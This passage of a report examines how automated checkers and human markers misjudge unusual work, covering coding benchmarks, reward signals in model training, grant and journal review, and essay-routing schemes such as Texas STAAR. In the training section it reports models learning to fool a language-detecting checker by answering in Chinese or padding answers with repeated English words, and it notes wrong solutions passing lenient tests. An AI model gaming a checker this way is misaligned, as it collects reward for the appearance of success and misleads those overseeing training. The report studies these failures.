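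OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model had struggled with them, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole set. If the other 362 tasks had no faults at all, about 10 per cent of the 500 would still have tests that were too narrow. That is a lot, given that OpenAI built the set by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with faults of this kind.

Narrow tests also gave an advantage to models that had seen the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

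OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that set too later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the set's tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main causes, and withdraws the recommendation.

Tests can also be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors by automatic checkers. In one study, a program that searched for loopholes found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Language models then wrote extra tests to close the loopholes, but 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the project's own correct solution.

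### When the verdicts train another model

AI developers also use answer checkers to train models. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A common method then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

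Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct, one in the usual form and one in an unusual form. An accurate checker gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If the checker rejects the unusual answer, the usual one gets 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training discourages the correct unusual answer as much as the wrong ones. If the unusual answer is the only correct one and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

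Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had a language model write four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the answers, but two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one mistake. The checker accepted most of the million or so answers, so the wrongly rejected ones were a smaller share of all the correct answers, though still at least about 10 per cent.

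The researchers then used the checker to train models on 5,000 hard problems. It wrongly rejected about 20 per cent of all attempts. Early in training, it found no correct attempt on 50 per cent of the problems, while the language models that reviewed its verdicts found none on only 35 per cent. So on 15 per cent of the problems, the model being trained had found a correct answer but got no reward for it.

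To fix this, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. This raised pass rates by up to 10 per cent on problems they had chosen because the answers were hard to check. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 51.8 without the fix and 54.5 with it, a modest gain given how many errors the rule-based checker made.

The gain may have been modest because a model can learn to write answers in a form that the checker accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme test in which a checker rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but this false-low rate soon fell. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese. Another, OLMo, learned to add repeated English words so that the language detector misclassified its answers. Both then improved at the task, though later than they otherwise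 would have. The checker had not changed; its false-low rate fell because the models stopped writing the kind of answer it got wrong. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model has no accepted form to switch to and learns nothing from that subject.

Checkers vary greatly in how often they reject correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based checkers rejected 7 to 14 per cent of correct mathematics answers on average and accepted almost no wrong ones. On a more varied collection of questions, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that one rule-based checker recognised 58 per cent of correct answers and another only 47 per cent. Using a language model as the checker does not necessarily help. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, while a rule-based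 checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

Removing the model solution doesn't eliminate wrongly low grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without a model solution and rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

It therefore matters which correct answers a checker rejects, as well as how many. If a checker randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. A checker that accepts no wrong answers and rejects a random 2 per cent of correct ones keeps 98 per cent of the signal. But if that 2 per cent is every correct answer of one unusual kind, *b* is 1 for that kind, and there is no training signal for it.

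*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) makes a similar objection to single error rates and describes a way to find the errors without human markers. A program rewrites the reference answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and submits it to the checker. Any rejection is certainly a false low. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four versions of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of such answers. The method can test only forms that somebody has programmed.

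These checkers mark only the final answer, so a model that reaches the usual answer by an unusual method still gets the full reward. When a model is trained on proofs, though, the grader marks the method itself. Qu and colleagues trained their model with the strict prompt, and an expert who read its proofs noticed a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues suggest that current training methods may favour this style. But most language models share the preference, and the team did not train a second model with the flexible prompt to see whether it would use a wider range of methods.

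## How human markers treat unusual work

A machine's mistakenly low mark does most harm when a person would have seen the merit of the work. If people also undervalue unusual work, the machine's errors are harder to see, because they are measured against human marks. Suppose the driver's logbook deserves a 6, but a human marker gives it a 5 and a machine gives it a 4. The machine appears to be one mark too low when it is really two marks too low. A grader trained on such human marks would also learn to undervalue unusual work.

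Much of the relevant evidence comes from science, where experts regularly judge work that departs from what they know.

### Novel grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it, giving 2,130 scores in total.

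A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords. The team measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, about one standard deviation, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as length. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

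The size of the penalty is uncertain. The experiment randomised which reviewers read which proposals, but nobody can randomise novelty without changing the idea. The unadjusted difference was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so the true difference could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues found that adding controls generally made the estimate more negative, and they argue that hidden differences between proposals are unlikely to explain the penalty. But the adjusted estimate uses only 689 scores on at most 72 proposals, which is not many for separating the effect of novelty from those of topic and author.

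The study also had no independent measure of quality. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misread ideas outside what they know, but accept that very novel proposals may have had poorer prospects. The results are therefore evidence that reviewers scored novel work lower, but they don't show how much of that work deserved higher scores.

Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If marking novel proposals down is a mistake, most reviewers seem to make it, so averaging more reviewers' scores would not remove it.

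The evidence on expertise is firmer because it comes directly from the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about 0.9 points between the most distant and the closest. Boudreau and colleagues suggest this is because experts notice more faults. They found no sign that closeness changed the penalty for novelty, though that estimate was very imprecise. An examination board that gave the logbook to a specialist might get a more careful reading, but it shouldn't expect a higher mark.

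### Late recognition and rejected papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, used the citations of 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 to study what happens to novel research after publication. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and took into account how difficult each combination was to make.

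Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in counts covering less than five years, and significantly more likely only in counts covering at least nine. The extra citations came from other fields. Researchers in the paper's own field, who were best placed to judge it quickly, cited it no more than usual.

NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a summary by the American economics institute that published an earlier version of the study, describes the finding as excessive caution by peer evaluators. This goes further than the data, which include citations and journals but no reviewers' scores. The closest measure to a mark is the journal's impact factor (average citations per article), which was usually lower than expected for novel papers. Leading journals may have rejected these papers or never received them.

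In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations, on average, than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals had rejected 14 of the most highly cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest for science editors, reports the researchers' suggestion that methods which raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

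That suggestion is plausible, but the 14 rejections do not establish it. Siler and colleagues measured quality by later citations, and manuscripts that were excellent by that standard may have been quite conventional. The journals may also have rejected some of them for being better suited to a specialist journal.

Other studies support the editors' general judgement. Clancy's research review, *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals in which papers with better recommendations from reviewers were more likely to be among the journal's 2 per cent most cited. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews received more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) compared previously rejected papers with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers did worse at 93 per cent of journals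 and received, on average, 40.3 per cent as many citations.

None of these results rules out rare mistakes about unusual work, for the same reason that a high QWK doesn't. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* (2017) concludes that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* generally did not reject work that was later highly cited. Its own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while the rejected manuscripts that other journals published averaged 13.7. But the standard deviation for those rejected manuscripts was 28.5, about twice their average. Because citation counts can't be negative, a few of them must have had far more than 13.7.

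### Agreement about originality

Human markers may do better when their instructions tell them to look for originality. *AI could improve assessments of childhood creativity* (Techo, 2023), from the University of Georgia, describes a study by Denis Dumas and colleagues of 10,449 answers from primary-school pupils to a creativity test. Five judges who knew nothing about the pupils rated the answers from 1 (most unoriginal) to 5 (most original). The judges agreed more when an answer was unusual, surprising and clever, and less when it was unoriginal, although Dumas had expected more disagreement at the top of the scale.

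One of the difficult answers came from a third-grade pupil asked for a surprising use for a hat: "you cut off the shade part and it will look silly." Judges' ratings ranged from 1 to 4. Some thought the answer unoriginal because the hat was still something to wear, while others found it funny and inventive for the pupil's age. Both readings are reasonable, and the judges disagreed about what the scale means as much as about the answer.

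Judges agreed more about original answers than unoriginal ones, which probably reflects something real about how people recognise originality. A five-point scale forces some agreement at the top, because an answer can average close to 5 only if nearly every judge gives it a 5, but it should have the same effect at the bottom, where judges disagreed more. The pattern did not hold for every group. Ratings varied more for highly original answers from gifted pupils, and for some pupils who were probably bilingual. Techo reports that Dumas suggested bilingual children formulate their answers differently, which makes the answers harder to rate.

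These judges were rating originality in short answers, which is much easier than deciding how much credit an original essay deserves for its argument. Judges can also agree on a wrong rating, as the grant reviewers did with their shared penalty. People seem to agree less when novelty is only one criterion among several. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) cites a test in which several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions. The editors agreed only modestly, and their disagreements came from loosely defined criteria such as novelty, fit and likely interest.

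### Merits that the rubric does not list

When two human markers admire the logbook and give it a higher mark than a machine does, their marks are better only if they admired something the examination was supposed to reward.

The Center for Assessment, an American non-profit organisation that advises on school testing, argues in *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* that such admiration can be a fault. It describes a question in which pupils study a table of facts about energy sources, choose one source and defend the choice. A marker who enjoys the humour or symbolism in an answer may fail to notice that a required element is missing, which the Center calls "rater bias in one of its most subtly unfair forms". A machine that ignores the humour would then be the fairer marker. Pupils who followed the published rules can reasonably complain if someone else gets a better mark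 for ignoring those rules.

The opposing argument is that nobody can list every merit in advance. A rubric describes only the good answers its writers thought of. For example, a marking scheme may describe only one of several valid proofs. If markers can reward only what is on the list, pupils will lose marks for ideas the writers did not think of.

The logbook makes the two arguments easier to compare. Suppose the rubric for the question about closing the main street awards six points as follows.

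| Criterion | Points | Logbook, read literally | Logbook, read for the purpose of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 1 | 0: the driver never states one | 1: by the last entry, the reader knows that the driver supports the closure |
| Supports it with evidence | 2 | 2: delivery times and customers | 2 |
| Answers the best objection | 2 | 2: the driver's own early complaints | 2 |
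| Has an introduction and a conclusion | 1 | 0 | 1: the dated entries make the argument easy to follow |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **6** |

The two experienced markers who gave the logbook a 6 instead of a 4 awarded the extra points for qualities in the rubric. The criteria require a clear position and an orderly argument, and the logbook has both, in a form that the rubric does not mention. The charge of bias is therefore wrong, unless the examination specifically tests whether pupils can write a thesis statement and a conclusion. If it does, 4 is the right mark and the two markers were too generous.

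Suppose another pupil writes a funnier logbook with no figures in it. It loses both points for evidence, so it can score at most 4. A marker who gives it a 6 because it is funny has done what the Center objects to. If humour deserves points, the board should put it in the rubric, so that every pupil knows it counts and every marker gives credit for it.

A marker can check for this bias by asking whether a conventional essay with the same evidence and gaps would get the same mark. The generous reading will sometimes lead markers to disagree about whether an unstated position is clear. A board can reduce this disagreement by describing the purpose of each criterion and giving markers a few unusual essays with agreed marks.

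The Center for Assessment's argument also supports trained graders less than it seems to. As the Center itself notes, these graders learn from human marks and usually do not match answers to the rubric. If the human markers were charmed by humour, the grader will learn to reward anything that tends to accompany it, and its marks will be no closer to the rubric than theirs.

### Choosing between research proposals

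Even when a language model is given the rubric, it may weight the criteria differently than people intend. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for research into AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody had run experiments on the proposals, so the standard was the preference of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

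The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5's score could be luck, because guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and testing 19 models makes a lucky top score more likely. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it could reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

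The human figure applies only to the clearest cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on the judgements they felt strongly confident about. So human experts also find it very hard to judge research ideas consistently, at least in the time they had here. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had also done little written reasoning and could not search the web.

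One of the models' errors resembles the literal reading of the logbook. Both people and models had a rubric with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. Judging by their explanations, the models still appear to have based 42 per cent of their predictions on how well the proposals answered the question when both addressed the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A grader that makes the same error might mark down an essay that approaches its question indirectly, even if the rubric allows it.

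TASTE measures research judgement in general and does not isolate unusual proposals. It may contain few of them, since one model wrote every proposal and the filtering removed pairs that nobody was confident about. It also counts any disagreement with the researchers' preferences as an error. If researchers undervalue good novel ideas, as the grant reviewers may have done, a model that correctly preferred one would lose marks.

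Results from experiments avoid that problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, so this does not show that the models in TASTE were right where they disagreed with people. To find out, researchers would have to carry out some of the disputed proposals and see which worked.

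## Spotting unusual work and sending it to a person

An examination board that uses a machine for most of its marking can still have people read some essays. This practice, called routing, helps only if the board picks essays that the machine has marked wrongly and the readers notice what the machine missed.

Suppose a machine marks 10,000 essays and scores 200 of them too low because they are unusual but good, like the driver's logbook. The board can have people reread 1,000 essays. If it picks them at random, readers will see about 20 of the 200. If it uses a detector that catches half of the 200, readers will see 100. Human readers may undervalue novelty too, so suppose they recognise the merit of 70 per cent of the unusual but good essays they read.

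| How the board uses 1,000 readings | Good unusual essays read | Marks corrected | False lows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20 | 14 | 186 |
| Detector that catches half | 100 | 70 | 130 |
| The same, with readers who recognise 90% | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Detector that catches all | 200 | 140 | 60 |

The detector that catches half of the unusual work leads to five times as many corrected marks as choosing work at random, but 65 per cent of the wrongly low marks remain uncorrected.

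Even a detector that recognised every unusual essay might do no better. If there are nine weak unusual essays for every good one, 2,000 of the 10,000 essays are unusual and the board can read only half of them. To improve on that, the detector would have to tell good unusual essays from weak ones, which is the judgement the grader got wrong.

### Rules that flag odd essays

The simplest detectors are rules about things a program can count. When ETS prepared e-rater for the GRE, it used flags for excessive repetition, irrelevance, unsuitable length and too many problems. Wendler and Bridgeman report that these flags together caught 96 per cent of the issue essays and 93 per cent of the argument essays that human markers had given a 0. The flags required a second human mark on only about 1 per cent of issue essays and 3 per cent of argument essays.

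But finding essays that deserve a 0 is a different task from finding good unusual work. A GRE essay gets a 0 if it does not respond to the question, and a program can often detect that from the words alone. The logbook answers its question, repeats little and is short but not tiny, so these flags might all miss it.

The length flag picked out good work by accident. Among the essays between 800 and 1,000 words that were flagged under ETS's original limit, 74 per cent of argument essays and 35 per cent of issue essays had earned a 6.

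Such a flag doesn't hurt the writer of a strong essay if it sends the essay to another human marker. But ETS also filtered e-rater's training essays this way, so keeping the 800-word limit would have excluded many of the best long essays from the training data.

In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others across tasks at detecting responses that the machine and human markers would score differently. A board therefore needs to test each flag separately.

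Texas uses rules of this kind on a much larger scale in its STAAR state tests. After a redesign, the tests had six or seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when a scoring engine would mark every answer and people would then re-mark a quarter of them. Texas Education Agency guidance says people must re-mark at least 25 per cent.

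The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that 28.2 per cent of 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts went to human markers. The state sent some at random, some because the scoring engine had flagged them as unusual, and some because the engine had low confidence in its own mark. The markers did not see the engine's mark, and theirs replaced it.

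Other flags led to a 0 without a person reading the essay. They covered essays of fewer than nine words, text copied over and over, answers mainly in Spanish, and essays with at least 80 per cent of their text matching the reading passage or the instructions. Most of these essays probably deserved a 0, but if a pupil made a clever argument by rearranging sentences from the passage, no person would see it.

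Sending work to a person also cannot help if the marking rules exclude that form of writing. The Texas human markers have their own codes for answers that are blank, off topic, illegible or not in prose.

### Distance from the training essays

A rule covers only the oddities its developers thought of. A more general method measures how much an essay differs from the essays the grader was trained on. Foltz, Rosenstein and Lochbaum (2013), in *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers*, tried this at the education company Pearson with 559 essays on a single question. The essays were written at about a late high school or early college level.

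The program measures a set of features in every training essay and calculates the average of each feature and how the features vary together. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance, D, of each new essay:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the new essay's list of features, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The board sends an essay to a person if D² is above a threshold.

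Unlike separate rules for each feature, the distance can catch unusual combinations. Suppose sentence length and word length correlate at 0.8. An essay that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.5. An essay with equally long sentences but words 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average has a D² of 22.5. Neither of its values is strange alone, but few writers combine them. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 1 per cent of essays have a D² above 9.2, so a threshold at that level would flag the second essay and pass the first.

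Features of real essays often don't follow a normal distribution. Foltz and colleagues examined measures of coherence, word patterns and readability, and only the readability measures came close. The others had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so a threshold based on that distribution would flag many essays that the machine could have marked accurately. Setting a better threshold requires more examples of extreme essays, which are scarce by definition. The study did not measure how many wrongly marked essays the method would catch.

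The method can also miss an essay whose features are only slightly unusual. In the earlier calculation with Ellis Page's thirty features, the logbook was one standard deviation below average on three features and average on the rest. If the features were uncorrelated, its D² would be 3. The average D² across all essays equals the number of features, which is 30 here. The logbook would therefore look far more typical than the average essay, although Page's grader would have put it 0.74 standard deviations below the mean. The features don't measure its dated entries and changing opinion, which are what make it unusual.

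How far an essay differs from the others doesn't show whether the machine marked it too high or too low. Foltz and colleagues compared human marks with a straight-line prediction based on average sentence length. The line predicted higher marks than people gave for essays with very short or very long sentences. This fits the view that most unusual essays are weak, so a board could not correct its marks simply by adding points to every essay the detector flagged.

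Texas uses a cruder measure of distance, based on the share of an answer's words that appeared in the engine's training essays. In a note on the first tests marked this way, in December 2023, the Texas Education Agency said it sends answers with unfamiliar vocabulary to people so that they "receive fair and accurate scoring". In spring 2024, human markers gave a 0 to between 97 and 100 per cent of the answers flagged for this reason, depending on the question. The agency therefore suggested it might stop sending them to people.

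Of the 1,868 third-grade essays with this flag, about 3 per cent, or some 50 to 60 essays, earned at least one point for ideas. Those children would get a 0 if the state treated this flag like its other unrouted ones. Not reading the flagged essays would save very little, because there were only about 5,600 across all grades, compared with the 942,000 essays the state sent to people.

### Low confidence

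A grader can also abstain, leaving an essay to a person when the grader is unlikely to mark it correctly. The Texas system estimates the chance of a correct mark with a separate statistical model. Developers take answers that the engine did not train on and record whether its mark matched the final human mark. The model learns which patterns in the engine's output usually accompany a match, and uses them to give each new answer a confidence value. The state sends the answers with the lowest tenth of confidence values to human markers. It retrained the engine during the testing period and applied this threshold to both versions, so it sent 16.5 per cent of essays to human markers for low confidence instead of 10 per cent.

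For short answers, the confidence signal worked as the state intended. Exact agreement between the engine and human markers was 15 percentage points lower on low-confidence answers than on a random sample, while agreement between two human markers was only 6 points lower. People could still mark many of these answers consistently when the engine could not.

Exact agreement between two people was 12 points lower on low-confidence essays than on the random sample, and agreement between human markers and the engine's two component models was 14 and 19 points lower. QWK fell by 0.27 between two people and by about 0.30 between the models and people. Many of these essays were therefore hard for both people and models to mark, perhaps because they fell between two marks. Texas has two people mark every essay it routes, which reduces the influence of one marker's opinion but doesn't make a borderline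 essay easier to mark.

A confidence model can also be wrong about unusual work. It learns from cases where the engine's mark matched or did not match a human mark. If few of those cases were logbooks, it has little data for judging whether a low mark on one is reliable. The engine could give the logbook a 3 with high confidence because the logbook's features resemble those of many weak essays.

This problem can make the machine's remaining marks more unequal. Suppose a grader marks 90 per cent of ordinary essays correctly but only 40 per cent of unusual ones. Each mark has a margin, which is positive if the mark is right and negative if it is wrong, and the size of the margin is the grader's confidence. The margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the board sends an essay to a person when the size of its margin is below 0.5.

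| | Ordinary essays | Unusual essays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if the machine marks everything | 90% | 40% |
| Sent to people | 18% | 37% |
| Correct among those left to the machine | 95% | 36% |

Abstaining widens the gap in the machine's accuracy from 50 percentage points to nearly 60. When a grader is usually wrong about a kind of essay, its correct marks tend to have small margins, so abstaining removes a larger share of the correct marks than of the wrong ones.

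The marking of unusual essays still improves overall in this example, because the board sends twice as large a share of them to people. If readers mark 70 per cent of those correctly, the share of all unusual essays with a correct final mark rises from 40 to 49 per cent. The board therefore needs to measure the accuracy of both the final marks and the marks left to the machine, separately for different kinds of work.

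A board that uses a language model to grade could ask the model how confident it is. Corsi and colleagues did this in their study of university assignments, collecting a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each mark. Each model gave about 4,100 ratings across 153 assignments and 27 prompts.

| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Share of ratings at the commonest value | Correlation with size of error |
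|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 56% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 3.0 | 47% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.1 | 39% | 0.11 |

A useful confidence rating would have a clearly negative correlation with error. Claude's ratings had no correlation with error, and the other two models were very slightly more confident when they were more wrong. A board that sent people the tenth of the work with the lowest confidence ratings would have done no better than if it had picked work at random. This result applies to ratings that a model states in its answer. A separate model trained to predict errors from the same graders' outputs, as in Texas, might be a better guide to errors.

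### Repeated marks and several graders

Another approach is to mark the same essay several times and check whether the scores vary. *SURE* (2026) uses this variation to select cases for human regrading. If a grader gives an essay 3, 5, 4, 6 and 4 on five attempts, a person should probably read it.

The method depends on the grader giving a misjudged essay different marks each time it marks it. Corsi and colleagues had each model re-mark 165 assignments five times with the same prompt and the temperature set to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output. On a scale of 100, the marks for each assignment had an average standard deviation of 0.01 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT. The models' average errors were more than 7 marks, so this variation could reveal very little.

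A higher temperature or a set of differently worded prompts would produce more variation in the marks, but it might still flag the wrong essays. A conventional essay on the border between 4 and 5 could get 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5, while the logbook gets 4 every time although it deserves a 6. The board would then send the conventional essay to a person but not the logbook. Varying the prompt could help if the wording changes how the grader applies the rubric. If one version told it to accept an unstated position, for instance, the logbook's mark might rise from 4 to 6 while a conventional essay's mark stayed the same.

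A board could also compare graders from different companies. This works badly when the graders make the same errors, as the three models in this study often did, because their grades for an assignment can match closely and all be wrong.

Corsi and colleagues also found that the models agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when marks are identical, was 0.92 there and 0.85 at Nottingham. High agreement therefore does not guarantee accuracy, but the result is weaker evidence against using disagreement to choose essays. The measure tends to rise when work varies more in quality, and human marks varied much more at Manchester Metropolitan than at Nottingham. The result also compares whole universities, while a board would want to know whether the models disagree more on the particular assignments they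 mark badly.

The Texas results suggest that disagreement between models can sometimes help identify essays that a person should read. The engine combines two models, and one of its flags picks out essays whose two scores differ by more than one point, along with very short essays that scored above the minimum. Expert markers read 2,075 sixth-grade essays with this flag and scored their ideas from 0 to 6. They gave 48 per cent a 0 and 14 per cent a 5 or 6. It is worth having people mark a group with so many very weak essays and a fair number of very strong ones, although nobody recorded whether the strong essays were unusual in form.

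### Checking human marks with a machine

The GRE uses a more expensive design, in which a person reads every essay and e-rater's mark is used only to check the human mark. If the two marks differ by half a point or less, the human mark stands. If they differ by more, a second person reads the essay, and it gets the average of the two human marks. If those human marks are more than one point apart, a third person reads it.

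ETS expected 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need a second reading. These shares are high because human marks are whole numbers, so a difference of more than half a point only means that e-rater's mark rounds to a different whole number. Most second readings therefore result from ordinary disagreements. The design still needs just over a quarter fewer readings than having two people mark every essay.

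Wendler and Bridgeman describe a test of the design on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The researchers used marks from one occasion to predict their total on the other, which came from at least four human readings.

| Marking of each essay | Predicted within half a point | Predicted within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |

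On the half-point measure, the check provided about 70 per cent of the benefit of adding a second reader. Ramineni and Williamson report that e-rater's marks were systematically too high or too low for some groups, but that using it only as a check, with limits on how far it could differ from the human mark, prevented those differences from harming test takers' scores.

Wendler and Bridgeman also discuss the fear that a machine will give a poor mark to brilliant but unconventional writing. They answer that a human reader should be an effective safeguard. This is largely right, since a person reads every essay, but the machine's error can still lower the mark because it affects which human marks get a second look.

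Suppose each reader has a 70 per cent chance of giving the logbook a 6 and a 30 per cent chance of giving it a 5, and e-rater gives it 4.9. If the first reader gives it a 5, the two scores are close enough for the 5 to stand. If the first reader gives it a 6, a second person reads it, and the result is 6 or 5.5. The final mark averages 5.6, compared with 5.7 if the board always used one reader or always used two. The loss is small here, but it affects work that e-rater underrates, because only the generous marks for that work get checked. A board could remove the bias by also sending a random share of the marks that are close to e-rater's to second readers and using the results to adjust its procedure.

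The GRE design would also need at least 14,100 human readings for 10,000 essays, far more than the 1,000 that the board in the opening example could afford.

### Keeping some checks random

Every detector misses some errors, and a board can't learn how many by reading only the answers the detector selects. Texas sends a random sample of roughly 10 per cent of answers to human markers and uses their marks to monitor and retrain the engine.

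Random checks also provide evidence when the public doubts the results. The Dallas Express reported that 8 in 10 written answers on the autumn 2023 English II exam, one of the first that Texas marked with the engine, received a 0. Chris Rozunick, the state's director of assessment development, denied that automated scoring had caused the fall in marks. The fall alone doesn't show the cause, since pupils may have written weaker answers or the standard may have changed. Comparing human and machine marks on a random sample from that exam would show whether the engine caused it.

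The state published such a comparison for spring 2024. On essays, the engine's average marks for ideas were within 0.04 standard deviations of the human average for every group the state reported, including boys, girls, Black, Latino and white pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils still learning English. QWK was between 0.87 and 0.89. These are good results for the engine as a whole, but the comparison did not group pupils by how they write.

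A former state marker told The Austin Chronicle that about 15 years earlier a pupil could get full credit for a fantasy narrative, and feared that the engine would give unusually "flowery" essays less than they deserved. This is one person's opinion, but Texas has the essays to test it. Its random sample for the tenth-grade question alone contained about 41,000 essays with human marks. If one essay in 500 took an unusual form, such as a fantasy or a logbook, the sample would include about 80 of them. Markers would only have to record each essay's form as they read it, and the state could then compare the engine's marks with theirs. Eighty essays would be enough to reveal a failure that affected many essays of this kind, but not one that affected only a few in a hundred.

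Random checks leave fewer readings for the essays the detector picks. In the opening example, suppose the board uses 800 of its 1,000 readings on the detector's picks and 200 on essays chosen at random from the rest. If the detector's success rate stays the same, it finds 80 of the good unusual essays, and the random readings find two or three more. With readers who recognise 70 per cent of these, the board corrects about 58 marks instead of 70. In return, it sees a few good essays that the detector missed, but too few to estimate how many others there are. A board of this size would need to combine several years of random checks to make that estimate.
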